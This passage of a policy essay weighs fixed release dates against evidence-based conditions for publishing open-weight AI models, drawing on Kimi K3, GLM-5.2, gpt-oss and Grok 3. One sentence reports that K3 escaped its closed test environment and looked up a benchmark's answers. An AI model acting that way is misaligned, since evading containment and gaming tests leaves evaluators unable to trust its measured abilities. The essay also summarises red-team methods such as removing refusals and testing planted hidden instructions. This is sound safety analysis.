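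Some people doubt that publication adds much danger even then. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that releasing the weights of the most advanced Chinese models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China's security. The United States has that power but already has stronger models. This argument concerns threats from one country to another, and the engineer's company publishes its models. A criminal group may need only a few copies, and it can rent the machines to run them.

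Repairs also work differently for model weights. A late software patch still protects the customers who install it, but a safer version of a model does not replace the copies already in circulation. Many of those copies will also have changed. Cheung and Wang report that Qwen alone has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. People may have retrained them, compressed them or merged them with other models, so no single update would repair them all.

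Many people also fail to install software patches, but the owner of a vulnerable phone has a reason to update it because the flaw usually endangers them. Someone using a model to plan attacks has every reason to keep the unsafe version.

### What remains of the comparison

The best reply to these objections, which concern how a deadline puts pressure on people, is that disclosure deadlines and release rules are alike in a more important way, because both replace a private decision with a public commitment. Without one, a vendor decides privately how long its customers should wait for a fix, and a developer decides privately how long to withhold its weights. Other people can plan around a published rule and hold the company to it.

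On this view, a developer can benefit from promising a release date even though nobody can enforce it. The developer makes the promise before it knows how profitable the model will be, when it is easier to be impartial. A promise could also have settled a dispute like Alibaba's before either side knew how much API income was at stake. Project Zero's deadlines similarly bind its own researchers, who might otherwise give a friendly vendor another month.

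This is a good argument for public commitments, but it does not favour dates over evidence conditions. A developer that publishes its thresholds and test methods before it trains a model also gives up private discretion, and it can still withhold a model that fails the tests.

What a developer commits to also matters. In the testing example, a developer that keeps its promise to release on day 11 does more damage than if it had promised nothing and released on day 15.

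## What dates and conditions have done in real releases

Developers have set release dates or conditions for only a few open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best-documented release with a date, and OpenAI's gpt-oss is the best-documented one with a condition.

### Eleven days with Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The company explained in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that it was still settling technical details with open-source maintainers and the firms that would host the model. It attached no safety condition to the date. With less than two days to go, 230 people had signed up for release news on Hugging Face's countdown page, *Kimi-K3* (2026).

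A week after the launch, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of K3's hacking skills based on two tests (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which UK AISI had also used on GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking at the time.

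| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached on the 32-step network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76% average comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never achieved full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading American models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

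K3 did better on the simulated network than its average suggests, because it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own if somebody gave it the task and a way in. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending it, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and its designers had included a route for the attack.

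The agencies' main finding was that K3 performed "significantly below" the best closed models. GLM-5.2 is the more useful comparison for deciding whether to release weights, because attackers could already download it. K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests, so publishing K3's weights probably added some risk. The policy DeepSeek wrote in December would have required a red-line analysis and the ethics committee's approval for a model in this position.

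The comparison with closed models also exaggerates how far behind K3 was for an ordinary attacker. The agencies tested the American models with their safeguards off, but the public can use them only with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from writing exploits or attacking the network.

Moonshot published the weights on schedule. Lv dates the release to 27 July, while other accounts say 26 July. Both are right, because the files appeared at about 7:30 p.m. on 26 July in New York, which was already the morning of 27 July in Beijing.

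### Would more time have helped?

The agencies said they could run only a selection of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3; they did not blame the eleven days. They called the results preliminary. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability has a wider margin of error than those for other models because it comes from ExploitBench alone. The assessment doesn't cover biology or any danger other than hacking, and the agencies do not report retraining the model.

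UK AISI had said in July that it would run its usual tests on K3 once the weights were public, so a longer hosted period alone might have produced little extra evidence. Moonshot could instead have offered the agencies a private copy of the weights. Its release date gave it no strong reason to do so, as a requirement to finish such tests before publishing would have.

The results came out four days before the deadline, and there is no sign that they affected the release. They were not alarming enough to show whether Moonshot would have broken its promise over a bad result. If the results had been bad, Moonshot could hardly have retrained and retested a model of this size in four days, so its only serious option would have been to postpone the release.

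People kept learning about K3 after its release. The security company Irregular found it much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 made progress on a harder set of tasks but had no confirmed successes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 escaped its closed test environment in August and found a benchmark's answers online. That is worrying in a model whose weights are already public. Nobody can know whether a longer hosted period would have revealed this behavior, or whether Moonshot would have considered it a reason to wait.

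### GLM-5.2, tested after release

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished assessing the model on 8 July, 22 days later, and published a summary on 17 July, when the weights had been available to download for a month.

The assessment of GLM-5.2 was broader than the one of K3. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its overall ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It helped write exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

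CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, both to prompts designed to get around its refusals and to hidden instructions meant to take over an AI agent. But people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so this resistance mainly protects honest users who want the model to ignore hostile instructions.

The agencies produced a narrow assessment of K3 in time for its release, while CAISI's fuller assessment of GLM-5.2 came too late. K3's announced date may have helped the agencies plan, as supporters of fixed dates expect. The joint assessment mentions the date in its opening sentence, so the agencies knew how long they had, and they published what they could before it passed. But the two projects also differed in scope and in the kind of access the testers had, so the date alone does not explain the faster result.

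An early assessment is useful to defenders even if the developer ignores it, because it tells them what to expect. For K3, they had four days' warning, enough to alert staff but not to repair much software.

### The next Kimi kept the date and lost some training data

Moonshot used almost the same timetable for its next flagship. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, twelve days later. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face, so Moonshot met the date or missed it by at most a day.

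This time the company had also changed the model. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, and Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at hacking during this training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, where a model earns rewards for completing tasks. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

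Moonshot then measured the effect of the removal with an in-house test that uses recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and three attempts to achieve full code execution.

| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, with the security data left in | 90.5% |

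The released version fails on 19% of tasks, twice the unfiltered version's 9.5%. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both figures. Removing the data did lower the score, but only by about a sixth of the 57 points that the extra training had added. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on security material again.

The table also shows that the choice of test can determine whether a model meets a release condition. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, which require full code execution, but never achieved full code execution on ExploitBench. If a release condition had allowed full code execution on at most 10% of tasks, K3 would have passed on ExploitBench and failed on Moonshot's test.

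Moonshot justified the release by saying it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). By Maier's account, it also said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This resembles an evidence condition, but Moonshot announced it together with the finished model and the release date, when it already knew the model would pass. Outsiders had no earlier version of the principle to compare it with.

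K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in UK AISI's later tests, though neither model completed the institute's hardest network. The result is consistent with Moonshot's principle, because Anthropic had stronger models by November. But the principle compares a model only with the abilities of closed models and ignores the restrictions that keep most people from using those abilities. Anthropic had kept Mythos 5's hacking skills from the general public, and five months later anyone could download a model that did as well in those tests.

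It is unclear what made Moonshot more cautious. In the week before the announcement, China proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware or search for software flaws, AsiaOne reported. The K3 findings may have embarrassed the company, or its staff may have become more worried as the model's hacking improved. Moonshot made the most important safety decision during training, before it set the release date, and the twelve days don't seem to have changed anything.

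### Grok 3 and a date that passed

In August 2025, Elon Musk promised to open Grok 3 in about six months, or by around late February 2026. He repeated the promise on 8 February, which TechBriefly mistakenly described as fulfilling it. Grok 3 had apparently still not been opened by early December, more than fifteen months after the original promise.

xAI unveiled Grok 3 in February 2025, so the model would have been a year old on the promised date and should have been easy to release on time. By the summer of 2026, people could download GLM-5.2, which CAISI compared in overall ability to a closed model from December 2025. Withholding Grok 3 for safety would have protected very few people by then, and xAI does not appear to have given safety as the reason.

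The delay probably hasn't done much damage either. Users who want open weights have better models to choose from, although researchers who want to study Grok in particular still cannot. The delay mainly weakens the idea that a public promise will hold a developer to its date. Musk repeated his promise when asked, and journalists remembered it, but xAI still hasn't published the weights.

Moonshot kept its release dates for two models near the front of the open-weight field, where more caution might have been worthwhile. xAI missed its date for an outdated model that needed little caution. Moonshot wanted other companies to host its models, while xAI had less to gain from giving its model away. In these cases, each company's business interest explains what happened better than the strength of its promise does.

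### OpenAI's two postponements of gpt-oss

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in March 2025 that the company would publish an open-weight model in the coming months. He said OpenAI would first evaluate it under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, and would do extra work because users would modify the model. The plan had both a rough date and a condition from the start.

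OpenAI postponed the release twice. In June, Altman delayed it until later in the summer, saying that an unexpected research result would be worth the wait. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again. He said that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that he didn't know how long this would take. He pointed out that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August, 25 days after the second postponement.

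Outsiders had good reason to wonder about the timing of the second postponement. Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, the same day, and OpenAI could have wanted more time to compete with it. Altman could have given the same explanation even if that were the real reason. His explanation is more believable because OpenAI published a study of the risks along with its own model.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who knew how to train models and had plenty of computing power. They began by rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained it in two areas:

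- **Biology:** It practised tasks related to creating biological threats and could use a web browser.
- **Hacking:** It practised capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

This went well beyond removing refusals, which is all that the published account of Inkling's fine-tuning describes. Removing refusals reveals only the abilities a model already has, because a model can comply with every request and still lack the skill to carry it out.

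OpenAI had published its thresholds in April, before the release. A model has "High" capability in biology or chemistry if it meaningfully helps a person with basic technical training create a known threat. In cybersecurity, a model can reach "High" by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting important software flaws.

The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model from that April, which the company had rated below "High" in both areas. Wallace and colleagues also compared it with other open-weight models, including Kimi K2. They concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase open models' biology capabilities but would not substantially advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

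This argument depends heavily on how well OpenAI had assessed o3. If OpenAI had underestimated o3, scoring below it would be less reassuring, and some outsiders had less than a week to test that model. The retraining was also limited to OpenAI's methods in the summer of 2025, and attackers can apply better methods and tools to the same weights years later. Still, the study examined the situation that matters for an open-weight release, a capable attacker with full control of the model, and it explained the method in enough detail for other researchers to criticise. OpenAI also had outside experts review the method before the release.

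The comparison with Kimi K2 shows that a baseline can move during a delay. K2 was not available to download when Altman first announced the project in March, but by August OpenAI was judging gpt-oss's added risk against it and other models. This competitor's release made gpt-oss look slightly safer to publish, although it did not change gpt-oss's capabilities.

Later testing has not overturned OpenAI's conclusion, but it has not repeated the experiment either. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, CAISI listed gpt-oss at 42.2% on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known flaws in web applications, and 49.5% on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. Those scores show that gpt-oss has some useful hacking skill, but not how much a determined attacker could add by retraining it. The hundreds of uncensored versions of gpt-oss on Hugging Face support one of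 the study's assumptions, that the model's refusals would not last.

Users seem to have lost little from the second postponement. They waited about three more weeks for a model that other open models soon overtook. The delay gave OpenAI time to finish its tests before an irreversible decision, and it gave the public a study that other developers could copy. A binding date in mid-July would have forced OpenAI to release the model before the extra testing was complete. The results supported release, so releasing on time would probably have done little harm, but Altman could not have relied on that in July.

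### Holding back GPT-2 and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had already taken an approach between the two rules when it released GPT-2 in stages. In February 2019 it published a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI wanted time to watch for misuse and to let outside researchers study the smaller versions. It set no date for the final stage and no test score that would trigger it.

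When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. But two graduate students had released their own copy of the full-size model in August, so the last months of waiting did not keep a model of that size out of reach. The episode shows that a developer can release a model gradually and still release all of it, which should reassure anyone who fears that every delay becomes permanent. But GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, so the episode offers little guidance on how long to hold back a model that can break into a company network.

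In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a closed model. The case shows that a leading developer will sometimes temporarily withhold a model, but it doesn't test fixed dates or evidence conditions for releasing weights, because OpenAI could have withdrawn a hosted model after launch, and released weights can't be recalled.

### What so few cases can show

In all of these cases, developers chose both the rule and the model, and they usually knew a great deal about the model when they made the promise. Moonshot was already running K3 and K3.1 Pro on its servers when it announced its dates, and it could have chosen not to promise a date for any model that worried it. Even if every such release were punctual and harmless, that would not show that dates are safe for models nobody has tested yet.

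OpenAI and Thinking Machines each tested a model before releasing it, and K3.1 Pro met the principle Moonshot announced with it. The conditions blocked none of these releases. Perhaps all three models were safe enough, or perhaps companies apply their conditions in a way that always lets models pass. We can't tell which from these cases, because even if three in ten candidate models would fail an honest test, three in a row would still pass about a third of the time.

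It is also hard for outsiders to tell when a condition has prevented a release, because a developer can test a model privately, dislike the result and never announce an open release. Missed dates are much easier to spot, as with Grok 3. The public record may therefore make dates look less reliable, and conditions weaker, than they are.

There is almost no evidence about the harm that followed these releases. Investigators seldom know which model an attacker used, and a criminal who runs a model on a private machine leaves no record with the developer. Even if police traced an attack to K3, the attacker might have succeeded with GLM-5.2 or another model if Moonshot had delayed its release. A few months without reported harm would also prove little, because the weights will still be available when someone finds a more effective way to misuse them.

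The cases are more useful for showing what each rule allowed a developer to do. OpenAI had not committed to a release day, so it was able to stop a week before its planned launch, and it used the time to test a retrained model. Outsiders knew from Moonshot's date when to expect K3, and government testers published something before then, but the date gave the company no reason to help them test more thoroughly. The Grok 3 case shows that a developer will keep to a date only if it wants to.

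No developer in these cases received a bad result shortly before a promised release. A case like that would be more informative. If the developer published anyway, the date would have caused the kind of damage critics fear, but if it waited and explained why, people would learn that its promise had always depended on the evidence.

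## Rules that combine a date with conditions

A developer can commit to a date by which it must announce a decision, complete a minimum period of testing or explain a delay, without promising to publish the weights on that date.

### A date for the decision

Under a decision date, the developer promises to announce by a stated day whether it will release the weights, and to publish its evidence at the same time. Unlike a fixed release date, this lets the developer withhold a model it has found to be seriously dangerous without breaking its promise. A developer that is only stalling still has to give a reason that outsiders can examine.

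The rule achieves little if the evidence is thin. A company could announce on the due date that it needs more tests, and say the same a few months later. The original commitment should therefore list what the announcement must contain, such as the version tested, the results, whether anyone retrained the model, and which planned tests were not run. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that this is feasible. It gives most scores with a margin of error and discloses that CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed, so readers can tell that the assessment does not cover the worst case.

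If the developer publishes its evidence and the weights at the same time, nobody can challenge the evidence before the release. A week between the decision and the release would give outsiders a chance to object.

### A minimum testing window

A minimum testing window sets the earliest day a developer may publish the weights. The window should start when outside testers have working access to the weights, not when the hosted service launches. Moonshot's hosting setup limited which tests UK AISI and CAISI could run on Kimi K3. CAISI didn't depend on Z.ai's service to test GLM-5.2 because it had downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers.

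Before release, only the developer can provide such a copy, and each additional copy makes a leak more likely. Moonshot might refuse to give unreleased weights to American and British government agencies, but it could choose a Chinese tester, such as Concordia AI, which evaluated DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

A window guarantees time for testing, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it well. The testers may be busy with another model, or the developer may wait and then release the weights regardless of what the testers found. The rule slows a hasty developer, but it sets no deadline for release, so it has no effect on one that is stalling.

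### When the evidence is unclear

A developer can release a model by default unless testers report a stated finding that blocks publication, or withhold it by default until it meets stated conditions. The two rules can use the same tests, but they lead to different decisions when the results are unclear or nobody has run the tests.

Suppose tests give no clear answer for 40 models, of which 36 are safe and 4 are dangerous. As in the earlier example, releasing a safe model does 10 units of good and releasing a dangerous one does 50 units of harm. Releasing all 40 does 360 units of good and 200 of harm, a net gain of 160, so it is better than withholding them forever. But suppose a later review can tell which models are safe, and the delay reduces the good each does from 10 units to 9. Withholding all 40 until the review and then releasing the 36 safe ones does 324 units of good and no harm.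 With these numbers, withholding by default is the better rule only if someone later reviews the withheld models.

The default also determines who benefits from poor testing. If models are released by default, a developer that wants to publish gains from weak tests, because a danger that nobody tests for cannot block the release. If models are held by default, the same developer has a reason to finish the tests, but also to choose easy ones. A developer that prefers to sell hosted access could leave the tests unfinished to avoid releasing the model. Holding by default therefore guards better against hasty releases but makes stalling easier.

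A rule has to define its blocking finding precisely, because small differences in wording can reverse the result. K3 completed the agencies' simulated company network in one of ten attempts. A rule against any model that can complete the network would have blocked it, while a rule against models that succeed in at least half their attempts would have allowed its release. The most capable closed models had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

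Scores also vary between tests of the same model. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the UK AISI / CAISI assessment of K3. With a limit of 22%, it would have passed in the first assessment and failed in the second. Treating scores close to the limit as unclear would avoid false precision, but the default would then apply in more cases.

### Extensions and repeat reviews

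A capped extension lets a developer postpone its release date by up to a fixed number of days if it publishes the reason. The cap prevents a two-week delay from becoming a year-long one. This rule is based on the 14-day grace period that Project Zero used to give vendors.

A software vendor asking for a grace period usually had a patch nearly ready, but a developer that has just discovered a dangerous ability in its model may not know whether it can remove that ability. OpenAI's second postponement of gpt-oss lasted about three weeks, so a 14-day cap on extensions would have run out before the company was ready. The cap should therefore limit how long a developer can go without announcing a decision, not how long it can withhold the model. If the danger remains when the extension ends, the developer announces that it is holding the weights back.

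Publishing the reason for a delay can be risky if attackers can learn from it what to try. The developer could give the details to a government tester and publish only the type of danger and the length of the delay.

Under scheduled re-review, the developer decides again at set intervals, for example every 90 days, whether to release each withheld model. This suits judgements of marginal risk, which change as open models improve and defenders repair their systems. It would also have required xAI to explain why Grok 3 was still closed.

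However, reviews can become a formality, and a careless rival's release makes the next review easier to pass. The number of reviews also grows, since a company that withholds four models a year would be reviewing eight every quarter after two years, unless it could drop those nobody wants any more.

| Rule | Who has to show what | Who can check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Decision date | The developer has to justify either choice | Anyone can check the day; experts can judge the evidence if it is public |
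| Minimum testing window | The developer has to show only that it gave access and waited | The outside testers |
| Release by default | Testers or a regulator have to show a stated danger | Anyone, if the blocking finding and the results are public |
| Hold by default | The developer has to show that the model meets the conditions | Only people who can see the full results |
| Capped extension | The developer has to justify the delay | Anyone can count the days, but the reason may be confidential |
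| Scheduled re-review | The developer has to justify continuing to withhold the model | Anyone can see whether a new decision appeared on time |

### Deadlines for informing the authorities

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also sets deadlines for sharing information about products such as apps, smartwatches and baby monitors, without setting one for the final outcome. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced that the Act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report both flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Organisations that support open-source software have the same duty to the extent that they help develop the product.

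The deadlines run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency:

- **24 hours:** The manufacturer sends an early warning.
- **72 hours:** It sends general information and an initial assessment.
- **Final report:** For an exploited flaw, this is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

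These deadlines apply to the report to a national computer security team, not to the patch or to telling the public. The team normally passes the report on without delay to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available, but it can wait in exceptional circumstances. The authorities therefore learn of a danger early, while the manufacturer still has time to fix the product.

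A similar rule for open weights could require a developer to notify a body such as UK AISI or CAISI within 24 hours of finding that a model had crossed a stated danger threshold, and to send its initial results within 72 hours. Officials would then know about a bad result before the release date, even if the developer still planned to release the weights.

Two parts of the law would need changing. First, it would have to require tests as well as reports. Manufacturers often hear about attacks from customers or researchers, but AI developers discover most dangerous abilities through their own tests, so they could avoid the duty to report by testing less. Second, the final report would have to be due before the weights are published. The 14-day deadline starts when a fix is available, but no fix can reach every copy of a released model.

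Officials checking compliance could confirm that a report arrived, but they would need internal records to find out when the company first knew.

### Kimi K3 under each rule

Moonshot's July release shows how these rules would work. Day 0 is 16 July, when Moonshot first offered K3 as a hosted service. The joint assessment came out on day 7, and the weights were due on day 11. Day 22 matches the time from the release of GLM-5.2's weights to the date on CAISI's report, although CAISI did not publish that report until day 31.

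The comparison assumes a decision date of day 11, a minimum window of 22 days, extensions of up to 14 days, and reviews every 90 days. Under the minimum window, outside testers get a private copy of the weights on day 0. The rule that holds by default is DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek wrote it five months later and it never applied to Moonshot.

| Rule | By day 7 (23 July) | By day 11 (27 July) | By day 22 (7 August) |
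|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed release date | Nothing | Publish the weights | Nothing more |
| Decision date | Nothing | Announce a decision with the evidence | Nothing more |
| Minimum testing window | Keep the weights private while testers work | The same | The window ends and Moonshot may publish |
| Release by default | Nothing, unless testers have already reported a blocking finding | Publish unless there is such a finding | Keep holding if a finding blocked release |
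| Hold by default | Treat K3 as L2 for hacking and begin the further analysis | Hold unless the analysis is complete and the ethics committee has approved release | The same, with no final day |
| Capped extension | Nothing | Publish, or postpone and give a reason | Three days remain before the extension ends |
| Scheduled re-review | Nothing | If withholding K3, set a review for 25 October | Nothing until the review |

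K3 would fall in L2, the middle tier, because its hacking skills lay between those of GLM-5.2 and the leading closed models. A developer following DeepSeek's policy would normally run its own tests before day 0, so it might have had approval ready by day 11. The public assessment alone could not have justified approval, because it did not cover the policy's other three risk areas.

By day 22, testers with the weights could have learned much more. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 included a second set of hacking challenges and tests of programming, science and mathematics. CAISI also hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether those instructions could take over the model. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved developing exploits.

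Even this would have left large gaps. CAISI's biology test measured whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. CAISI also did not retrain the model to make it more dangerous. A 22-day window for K3 would therefore need a list of required tests. Without one, the extra eleven days might add many scores but leave the most important questions about open weights unanswered.

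The extra delay would also have made some people wait longer to use K3 at all, because Moonshot was no longer accepting new subscribers and other companies were not yet hosting the model. Still, eleven more days is a short wait for people who could then keep the model permanently.

A longer hold would probably have lost much of its purpose by the October review. By 24 September, Hedlin was listing DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash among the most capable open-weight models. V4.1-Flash did far better than K3 on Moonshot's own hacking test, and by that test K3 would have dropped to L1 for hacking. This is a strong argument for scheduled reviews, because the original reason for withholding a model can disappear within three months.

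A developer can also combine fixed dates with evidence conditions. Moonshot could have given testers K3's weights on day 0 and promised to decide by day 25 whether to release them. The plan could have allowed release from day 22, but only if the testers had completed a published list of tests. If Moonshot had withheld K3, it would have had to make a new decision 90 days later. This plan would have prevented both a rushed release and an unexplained delay, though Moonshot could still have misjudged the evidence.

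### What governments and their advisers proposed in 2026

Some Chinese scholars would go further than tiered controls like those Chen Bing proposed. Cheung and Wang describe Huang Li's proposal for a "negative list" of models that developers may not release openly. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the criterion about computer flaws would bar the open release of K3 and most other models that are good at programming.

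China's Ministry of Commerce has talked with leading developers about limits on the most advanced models. By late July, this tiered approach was not yet law, but a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining it to a general audience.

China's government could already stop a release. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) infers that officials did not consider the risks of V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 unacceptable. He expects them to intervene if security risks that developers cannot reduce come to outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. Even then, they might require developers to filter dangerous material from the training data or strengthen refusals instead of banning open weights. Intervening on that basis would amount to an evidence condition, but developers would not know the threshold in advance.

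Cheung and Wang write that the United States has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect. In July 2026, the debate in Washington turned to banning open models from particular countries or labelling their origin. A model's origin is much easier to check than how dangerous it is, but checking origin is a poor substitute for testing the model.

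A voluntary White House framework provides for reviews of certain closed frontier models for hacking risks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the framework apparently does not yet cover open models. It therefore appears to leave out the models that developers cannot withdraw after launch.

Under Hedlin's plan, the government would pay American developers for open models instead of imposing a ban. It would pay only on delivery, so a developer would have to prove that its model met the performance and safety criteria. This would give developers a reason to finish their tests, but a company could still ignore the offer and publish an unsafe model. Some government agencies would also prefer secure open models when buying AI, which would add to the reward.

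None of these proposals specifies how many days a review of open weights may take. A mandatory review without a time limit could cause the indefinite delays that Lambert fears. A government that set a deadline would also have to decide what happens when officials miss it. Automatic approval would give developers a reason to submit confusing applications, and automatic refusal would let an understaffed agency block models by doing nothing.

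### If rivals follow no rule

A developer can object that holding back a model is pointless if a competitor publishes an equally capable one the following week, because the developer loses customers and attackers download the competitor's model. Events in the summer of 2026 give this objection some support. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 just after the US government had restricted Anthropic's newest models, and that GLM-5.2 codes about as well as some leading closed models for as little as a quarter of the price. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for the model.

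The objection is much stronger against a long hold than against a short test, because competition removes most of the benefit of waiting half a year but little of the benefit of testing for a few weeks. Suppose that rivals publish a comparable model after 60 days on average, with the same chance every day. The developer then has an 83% chance of completing an 11-day wait before they publish, and the wait delays public access to the ability by about 10 days on average. With a 180-day wait, the chance falls to 5% and the average delay is only about 57 days.

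The objection is largely correct for a model that adds no marginal risk, and a sensible rule would let the developer publish such a model after a light check. But K3 was stronger at hacking than any earlier open-weight model, so Moonshot's decision affected what attackers could download that week.

Only a few developers can build such models, and at least some of them consider safety. DeepSeek wrote its tiers while competing with Moonshot and Z.ai, and Moonshot removed security material from K3.1 Pro's training. Liu reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. These companies may also have had commercial reasons, and OpenAI and Anthropic delayed development rather than an open release. Still, each accepted some disadvantage without waiting for every rival to do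 the same.

Governments could reduce that cost by making similar demands of each other's companies. Hedlin argues that the United States and China would find this easier if both had leading open-weight models, because each would give up something comparable. An American proposal to restrict open models would otherwise look like an attempt to hold back China's industry. Webster suggests that Beijing might act in time because Chinese models trail the best American ones. Chinese officials may therefore expect to see a new danger in an American model first and still be able to block a Chinese release.

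Until governments agree, a developer could promise to review its own model early whenever a rival publishes a comparable open model, instead of waiting for the next 90-day date. The review should not lead automatically to release, because the rival's model may be weaker in biology even if it is equally good at hacking. This promise limits what the developer loses by being careful, but it cannot protect anyone from a rival that publishes a more dangerous model first.
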